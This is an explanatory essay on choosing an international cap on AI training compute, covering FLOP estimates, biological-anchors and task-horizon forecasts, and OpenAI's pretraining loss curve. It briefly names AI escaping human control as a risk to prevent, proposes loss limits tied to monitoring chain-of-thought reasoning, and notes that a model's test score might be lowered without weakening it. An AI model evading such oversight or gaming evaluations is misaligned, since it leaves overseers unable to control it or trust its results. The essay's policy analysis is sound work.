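# Choosing a training-compute cap when nobody knows where danger begins

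## What a training-compute cap limits and what is unknown

A training-compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Its proponents think a sufficiently capable model could do catastrophic harm, and they want governments to agree to stop before anyone builds one. Existing laws in the European Union and California attach duties to large training runs but do not forbid them. Some people in the industry now want to go further too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". A cap is one such tool, and its drafters must choose the limit.

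### Counting operations

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts as it works through training data. The unit for this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to make a model, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

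For language models, a rule of thumb gives the total before anyone switches on a chip: multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), then by six. The six comes from what happens to each parameter at each token. The computer spends about two operations making a prediction and about four more working out how to correct the parameter afterwards. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

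6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the calculation counts only those parameters.

Many developers publish neither their parameter counts nor their token counts, so Epoch AI estimates the training compute of some of their models from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, a Chinese model, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Errors of this size matter little in a survey of the field, where the differences of interest are factors of ten. They would be a problem in enforcing a treaty, so inspectors would need the developer's own records or some way of monitoring the chips.

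### What counts as training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection of it. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by showing it chosen examples (fine-tuning) and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good outputs. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Running the finished model is called inference. One request takes very little compute, but the requests over a popular model's life can add up to far more compute than its training used, and a cap on training does not limit them.

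Proposals and laws differ on which stages of training count toward the total. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining. They argued that published research linking compute to performance is based on pretraining compute, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that re-measuring a model each time another company adjusted it would be a great burden. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an example treaty that caps training and post-training separately. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* sets the training cap at 10^24 FLOP and the post-training cap at 10^23 FLOP. The post-training cap would also apply to further work on existing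 models.

The case for counting pretraining alone has weakened since 2024. Until about September of that year, most language models received a hundred times more pretraining than post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Researchers then found ways of scaling up reinforcement learning that let a developer cut pretraining roughly tenfold and keep the same performance, though the figure varies with the test. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still outperformed it on many tasks. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If a cap covered only pretraining, a developer that reached it could keep adding compute in post-training.

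Counting every stage closes that loophole but leaves smaller ones. A developer can use a large model to write training material for a small one, and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the large model's. The usual count also leaves out the experiments that come before the final run, and companies may spend more on those than on the run itself.

### From 10^22 to 10^27

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which comes to $490 million at about $2 an hour. It also estimates that the run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the price was close to $1 million per 10^24 FLOP. MIRI gives the same round figure. The costs below apply that price across the scale to make it easier to interpret.

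| Training compute | Models near this level | Rough cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | A smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (about 2 × 10^22) | $10,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-v2 (1.0 × 10^24); DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) | $1 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | Inflection-2 (1.0 × 10^25); GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | $10 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25); Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26, a speculative estimate) | $100 million |
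| 10^27 FLOP | Grok 3 and Grok 4, at about half this level | $1 billion |

These estimates are on the low side because they assume the chips were kept busy. Elsewhere, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses only 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed, and reinforcement learning 5% to 20%. At $2 an hour, 10^24 FLOP of pretraining would then cost between $1.6 million and $3.7 million, and the same amount of reinforcement learning between about $3 million and $11 million. These figures exclude salaries and the cost of failed experiments.

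At the lower end, a small company could carry out a run, and it would be hard to spot. MIRI calculates that 16 H100 chips running at their full rated speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At that speed, a thousand chips would need less than two weeks. At the upper end, 10^27 FLOP would be enough to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, a million times, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

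The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 is the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, but the leading companies now mostly keep such figures secret, so outsiders have to guess. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one commenter estimated that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the company's next big pretraining run would take about 1.5 × 10^27. Training compute is a loose guide to ability in any case, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

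### Why compute and not capability

A cap on training compute lets a regulator refuse permission before a model exists. Forbidding the dangerous ability itself would make more sense, and MIRI says it would prefer to, but a developer finds out what a model can do by testing it after training, and MIRI fears that a dangerous model may by then be impossible to contain. Large runs tie up thousands of chips for weeks or months (Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1-405B, by Epoch AI's count), so companies work out the total compute beforehand for their own budgets, and a regulator can ask for that figure.

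Heim and Koessler add several practical advantages. Compute is a single quantity that is easy to calculate. Firms that rent out chips can check how much a customer has used without seeing the model's design or data. Compute is also hard to game, because using less of it with the same methods makes a model weaker, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a particular test without weakening the model. And because compute costs money, a limit set at the right level doesn't affect universities and small firms.

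However, compute is only indirectly linked to harm. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler accept all three links but consider them loose, and conclude that compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it to select models for closer scrutiny, then use capability tests to decide what happens next. A cap relies more heavily on compute as a proxy, because a training run that it prevents produces no model to test.

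### The danger level

Suppose a government has decided which capability it wants to prevent. The danger level is the training compute at which a model would first have that capability, given the algorithms available at the time. We write this level as 10^T FLOP. A cap below it prevents the capability, but a cap above it does not do so reliably. Nobody knows T, and this uncertainty has three parts.

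One unknown is where T lies today. MIRI says that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other model with a notable dangerous capability. The obvious tool for finding out would be scaling laws, the formulas that researchers fit to small training runs to predict the loss of a large one. They predict loss well, but to get from loss to a danger level, someone would have to show which loss corresponds to, for instance, the ability to run an AI laboratory unaided. Researchers have tried to link loss to capabilities through standard tests, but a good score on a test may not carry over to real work. Scaling laws also hold only for fixed algorithms and data of fixed quality, and developers are improving both.

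That improvement also lowers T, even if no one builds a bigger data centre, because each year developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability shrinks about threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude, and believes that the recent pace is faster. If T stood at 26 today, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would be a factor of ten below the danger level, but at the threefold rate the danger level would fall to the cap in a little over two years. A treaty that also restricted research could slow the fall, though we can only guess by how much.

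There may also be no single T to find, because risk might rise gradually with compute instead of starting at one point. The usual evidence for a sharp starting point is GPT-3. Its early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics reply that many such jumps come from the scoring. If an answer earns credit only when every digit is right, steady improvement doesn't show until near the end, whereas partial credit would show gradual improvement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* partly accepts this criticism but points out that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either correct or not and a car either crashes or does not. A cap below a sharp starting point would avoid the danger, but if risk rises gradually, every cap lets some through, and whoever sets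 it has to decide how much risk to accept for the sake of more capable models.

Where danger begins depends on which harm the cap is meant to prevent, because different capabilities will become dangerous at different amounts of training compute. The usual candidates are AI that can carry out AI research by itself, AI that escapes human control, and AI that helps people build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the last two among the main catastrophic risks.

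### One number, two errors

Whoever sets the cap must therefore choose a number without knowing T, and may set it too low or too high. If the cap is too low, it forbids models that would have been safe, and people lose their benefits; MIRI, which favours a low cap, concedes that this could "leave a huge amount of value on the table". If the cap is too high, someone may lawfully train the model that the agreement exists to prevent. Lowering the cap reduces that risk but increases the risk of forbidding safe models.

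Evidence that would settle whether a cap is too high or too low tends to arrive late. A safe model trained just under the cap shows only that danger begins at some higher amount of compute for that model's methods, not how much higher. Clear proof that the cap was too high could be a dangerous model that has already been trained. There might never be proof that it was too low, because nobody would have trained the larger models needed to provide it.

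## The biological anchors forecast: putting probabilities on dangerous compute

A government that cannot learn T in time can still judge how likely each possible value is. That judgement is a probability distribution, with some chance that danger begins below 10^25 FLOP, some chance that it begins between 10^25 and 10^26, and so on. The best-known distribution of this kind comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when AI might transform the world economy, so she first estimated how much compute it would take to train a model that could do this. She based her estimate on comparisons between AI training and the natural processes that produced human intelligence.

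Epoch AI summarises the definition of transformative AI (TAI) as a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Cotra had in mind economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%. Helping someone build a biological weapon probably takes less ability than transforming the economy, so T for that harm would be lower than Cotra's figures. She also held algorithms fixed, and estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020 and a few more years of work on applying them.

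### Six comparisons with nature

The anchor that requires the least compute is one human lifetime. Cotra estimated that a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying the two gives 10^24 FLOP. She doubted that machines could learn so efficiently, since GPT-3 had already read as much text as a person could in about a hundred lifetimes. She therefore raised the figure a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily", as she put it.

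The other extreme is evolution, which had to produce the brain's design before any child could use it. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and that about 10^21 of these animals were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed about 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra put most of her weight on a less direct comparison. Suppose that a transformative model is an ordinary neural network, but large enough to do about as much computation per second as a brain. To estimate what training it would take, she multiplied three quantities:

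training FLOP = (FLOP per second of experience) × (horizon length in seconds) × (number of horizons).

A second of experience is the time the model needs to process what a person takes in during one second. The horizon length is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A change to a model that predicts the next word can be judged at once, but a change to one that is learning to run a business might take months to judge. The number of horizons is in effect the number of training examples. Cotra estimated this number from past systems at about 1,700 × (parameters)^0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

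She tried the formula on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She assumed it had 3 billion parameters, ran at 10^11 FLOP per second (a tenth of her figure for a mouse's brain) and had a horizon of one hour. Training it would take about 6.5 × 10^10 examples of 3,600 seconds each, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, close to the amount later used to train GPT-4.

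She assumed that a transformative model would run at 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She was most uncertain about the horizon length. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as quickly as people do. Natural selection shaped that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training for it might need equally long horizons. But human teachers can reward a good first step without waiting for the final result, and skills that a model learns over minutes may carry over to longer tasks. She therefore split the comparison into three cases, with horizons of up to 17 minutes, up to about 12 days, and up to 32 years.

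The last comparison, with the genome, assumes the same long horizons but a smaller model. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so evolution searched a far smaller space of designs than the brain's hundreds of trillions of connections would suggest. A model with 750 million adjustable numbers would need far fewer examples. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build such a small model, but she thought the genome might indicate how much of a larger model's training needed long horizons.

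| Anchor | Median training compute, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 FLOP (10^27 before an adjustment) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

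### Combining the anchors

Each anchor is a distribution spread over many orders of magnitude around its median. Cotra combined them in a weighted mixture. For instance, the chance that 10^30 FLOP would be enough is the chance under the lifetime anchor times 5%, plus the chance under the short-horizon anchor times 20%, and so on down the table. The median of the mixture is somewhere above 10^34 FLOP, within the range of the medium-horizon anchor.

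Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She thought it about 90% likely that evolution's compute or less would be enough, because AI had already matched some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a tiny fraction of that compute. She put 80% on the long-horizon figure or less, then divided that 80% among the lower-compute anchors by how plausible she found each.

Before combining the anchors, Cotra reduced the probability at their low ends. The largest training run of 2019, for DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar, had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much compute could produce a transformative model, some company would already have built one and profited from it, so she set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to zero. Between 10^23 and 10^27 she applied a steadily shrinking discount, and above 10^27 she applied none. This removed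 about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, which raised its median to 10^28, and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors barely changed.

She converted amounts of compute into dates by projecting when somebody could afford each amount. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending on one training run would rise to at most 1% of the largest economy's output. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the resulting probabilities of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

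### Whether brains are evidence about machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought the whole exercise worthless. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations. The first is set in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who, like Cotra, had compared computers with brains, and who had projected in his book *Mind Children* that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers may use a resource so differently that we can't infer the machine's consumption from the brain's. For example, a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody could have predicted when AI would arrive by asking when computers would draw 20 watts. He also expected researchers to find a wholly new method before the brute-force approach succeeded, which would make Cotra's dates too late.

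Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. He argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method sets limits on AI timelines rather than pinpointing them. Training one enormous model with known techniques is an expensive way to get transformative AI. If it would work at a given cost, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can pay that much, and a cleverer method would only bring it forward.

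This defends Cotra as a forecaster but does little to help someone set a cap. An upper bound on T shows that a cap above it would be useless. Whoever sets the cap needs to know how low T could be, and the two men hardly disagreed about that, because both accepted that someone might find a method that needs less compute.

A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra announced her work, argued that anyone who distrusted the brain comparisons could enter a different distribution of compute requirements and keep the rest of the framework. The commenter's own distribution would have been well below Cotra's. This is a fair defence of the framework, but it leaves the choice of distribution to the user. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) recounts a related complaint from the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist that, despite the model's complexity,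 the answer depended on one or two parameters that Cotra had largely guessed.

### Davidson's model and the direct approach

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a successor to Cotra's model. Cotra had projected the progress of chips and algorithms from past trends. In Davidson's model, AI also contributes to that progress. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more human tasks, including AI research and chip design, so better algorithms and more compute arrive sooner. Astral Codex Ten reports that this change moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

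For setting a cap, the dates matter less than how Davidson described the path to full automation. He asked how much more effective compute it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Somewhere between those two points, AI starts speeding up the research that lowers T. If he is right, a cap just below the compute for full automation would be too high, because that feedback would already have begun.

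Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI dropped biology altogether in *The Direct Approach* (2023). They began from the fact that loss has a floor. Even a perfect predictor of human writing would sometimes be wrong about the next word, because people are not fully predictable. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the floor measures how much, on average, each token gives the model away. Now imagine an ideal judge who reads a text and must decide whether a person or the model wrote it. The evidence adds up token by token, so the number of tokens the judge needs is roughly

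ln(odds required) ÷ (excess loss per token).

An ideal judge who wants odds of 20 to 1 needs ln 20, or about 3, units of evidence. That takes 300 tokens, about a page of text, if the model's excess loss is 0.01 per token, and 3,000 tokens if it is 0.001. Human readers are worse judges, so a model could fool them for longer, and Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted for this.

They then linked imitation to ability. If nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's over the full length of a paper, the model can presumably do the paper-writing part of a scientist's job. Scaling laws give the compute needed to reduce the excess loss to that point. The method is appealing because it uses measurements of real AI systems. However, researchers must estimate the floor by extrapolation, and small errors in that estimate matter a great deal once the excess is tiny. The result is also another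 upper bound, because a model could do excellent science in a style no one would mistake for a person's, and reinforcement learning rewards results whether or not they look human.

### Forecasting from task lengths and indices

By 2026 the best-known forecasters had largely stopped basing their forecasts on raw FLOP. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This differs from Cotra's horizon, which concerns feedback during training. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025.

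The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, built its model around such measurements. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. The model used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, so it still depended on compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted to "huge weaknesses" in this step. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any does, and people disagree strongly about how quickly time horizons will lengthen as effective compute grows. The three forecasters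 now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They kept only the futures simulated by their model that matched this speed-up. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the stage at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, was February 2027.

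Simpler extrapolations gave somewhat later dates. One used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The authors estimated how much each additional point speeds up software research and projected the trend forward. This put the milestone in July or December 2027, depending on how much AI had already been helping a year earlier. Extrapolating from self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. Weighing all this, every author expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

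Forecasters have good reasons for changing the unit. Most compute totals are secret, and they become outdated quickly as algorithms improve, but an outsider can test a finished model without knowing how much compute was used to train it. Even Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) measures the pace of progress "in effective compute or something like ECI".

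The change makes it harder to set a cap, though, because these methods yield dates and scores that a drafter has to convert back into FLOP. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is expected in 2027, the drafter still has to estimate the size of the training run that would produce it. Anthropic's next large pretraining run, at a guessed 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, plus reinforcement learning would suggest a T between 27 and 28, but the milestone might instead come from better methods applied to a smaller run.

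### How the 2020 distribution has aged

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her dates earlier, giving transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, come to think that short-horizon training might be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. Progress has continued to exceed her expectations. In early 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her mid-January predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

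Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error in the 2020 dates to the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close to the actual figures. Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, a field where researchers had already made the easy gains, and had then lowered the rate. She said she had researched this part of her forecast least. With Epoch AI's figures, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

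The same growth rate allows a rough check of the anchors. GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since then, the best models of 2026 are equivalent to about

10^23 × 10.7^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP

with 2020 algorithms. The frontier has therefore passed the median of the lifetime anchor without producing a transformative model, which counts mildly against that anchor. At the same pace it would reach the short-horizon median in late 2027 and the medium-horizon median in 2031.

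The November forecast and the recalculated date of 2030 imply different things about Cotra's distribution. If AI reaches her standard around 2030 or 2031, her estimate of the compute required was about right and only the growth rate was wrong. If AI reaches it in 2027, the requirement was nearer 10^30 or 10^31 FLOP, in roughly the lowest fifth of her distribution. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a less demanding milestone than a transformed economy, but it may be the one that a cap needs to prevent.

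The error about algorithms also matters for the cap, because T falls as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of threefold a year, progress since 2020 would have cut the compute required by a factor of about 700. The short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP would now be about 10^28, and the medium-horizon median about 4 × 10^31. At the rate Cotra assumed, the reduction would have been only four- to eightfold, leaving the short-horizon figure above 10^30. A treaty drafted in 2020 on her assumptions would now put the danger level about a hundred times too high, even if she had chosen the right anchor.

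### From a distribution to a cap

Suppose the cap is 10^c FLOP and some developer trains right up to it. The chance that this lawful run is dangerous is the chance that T is no higher than c, so choosing a cap means choosing a percentile of the distribution. A cap at the median would carry a 50% chance of permitting a dangerous run. A government willing to accept a 1% chance would have to set the cap at the first percentile, and to find that percentile it needs to know the shape of the distribution's lower tail.

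These methods offer the least guidance on that low-compute tail. Cotra's estimate of it rests on the argument that companies would already have built anything so cheap and so valuable. The details of that argument hardly mattered when she was forecasting dates, because removing a few per cent of probability from the near future barely moves a median of 2052. But they could determine where a cap is set. The argument also depends on profit, and no company expects to get rich from a model's ability to help build a biological weapon, so it gives no reason to think such a model would already exist. The direct approach gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't show how much probability belongs in the tail.

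Past forecasts suggest that forecasters give too little probability to extreme outcomes. Cotra's 2020 distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that in August 2026 even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Other forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Errors in both directions are a reason to widen the distribution, and widening it lowers the first percentile even if the median stays the same.

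The running example uses one fixed distribution to compare ways of choosing a cap. T is normally distributed with a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 2, in powers of ten, which puts about 95% of the probability between 10^24 and 10^32 FLOP. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The mean is close to the short-horizon anchor after six years of threefold progress, and the 95% range also includes the medium-horizon anchor.

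| Cap | Chance that T is at or below the cap |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.7% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 31% |
| 10^28 FLOP | 50% |

The forecast can also turn an accepted risk into a cap. Accepting a 10% chance of danger gives a cap of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and accepting 1% gives about 2 × 10^23. The 1% cap depends more on the spread than on the mean. Raising the mean by one order of magnitude raises this cap by the same amount, but adding one order of magnitude to the standard deviation lowers it by 2.3 orders. With a standard deviation of 1, the 1% cap would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-4. With a standard deviation of 3, it would be 10^21, less than the smaller version of GPT-3 used.

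About a quarter of the example's probability lies below 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's training run. The example keeps that quarter even though no catastrophe has happened so far, because a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for, and because outsiders do not know what a company's best unpublished methods could do with 10^26 FLOP. Someone who took the absence of a catastrophe as proof of safety would remove it, much as Cotra removed everything below AlphaStar's training compute.

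## OpenAI's loss curve: whether danger begins at a sharp point

The running example assumes that danger begins at one definite amount of compute, but risk might instead rise gradually. In November 2026, OpenAI published relevant data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki 2026). Pachocki disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and linked levels of loss to the abilities that had appeared at them. He proposed that AI companies agree on loss levels they would not go below until they could monitor their models better.

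### Thirteen models on one scale

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. A model reads the code token by token and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next).

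A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the correct token. The table converts Pachocki's other figures the same way. It also shows the abilities he associates with each level, as listed by the German site KIberblick in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
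|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | below 0.80 | above 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

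Ten percentage points separate the model behind the first ChatGPT from one that solves problems mathematicians could not. Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to a model near 0.76, solutions to long-open problems began appearing one after another in a thread on the company's chat system. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them on 6 October, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). It counted 63% of these as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases.

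Loss has also begun to fall faster. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, analysed the 13 published figures with Denain and Cunningham. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), they found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in five or six months, compared with about three years at the earlier rate.

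### Limits without a number

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit to staying below the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a named milestone, and then a further limit would apply. His example is a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Companies would also agree on ways to test models and to check one another's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect.

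In OpenAI's next essay, on 30 November, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. They gave no number for a limit, and the Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that they named no outside body to verify such a pause.

Pachocki concedes several weaknesses in his measure. Each company tests on its own data, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared directly with a loss at Google. Loss also does not show which tasks a model can do. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss. KIberblick adds that Google DeepMind researchers showed in January that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the better one.

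He also admits that nobody knows how low loss can go, which makes it very hard to convert a loss limit into a compute cap. Suppose that the excess over the floor shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, roughly what DeepMind's Chinchilla study found for ordinary text in 2022. With fixed methods, getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would then multiply compute by

((0.76 − floor) ÷ (0.69 − floor))^(1/0.15).

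The answer is about 4 if the floor is 0.4 and about 46 if it is 0.6. A drafter would also need to know how much compute the model with a loss of 0.76 took, but OpenAI plotted its losses against dates rather than compute. Raschka said he would love to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would also help anyone who has to set a cap.

### Doubts about the curve

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One of his objections is that OpenAI measures loss on code. Developers now put more code into training, so recent models may have improved at predicting code much more than at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided this kind of comparison. They trained models on different collections of text and compared them by test scores, because they decided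 that loss on one fixed dataset could not rank them fairly.

There is some evidence against Ord's objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the loss of 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his conclusions did not depend on which he used. OpenAI's models may behave differently, though. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubts that the curve is an artefact but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

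He also passes on a concern that OpenAI's figures may understate the progress made around 2024. GPT-4o uses a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's, so its tokens tend to be longer and harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, loss fell somewhat faster before 2026 than it appears, and the later acceleration was less dramatic.

Even a real acceleration may have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Brockman described the model that ended this period, in about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI also caught up quickly on compute, loss would drop steeply when plotted against dates but might still fall smoothly when plotted against FLOP, which is the only plot that matters for a compute cap.

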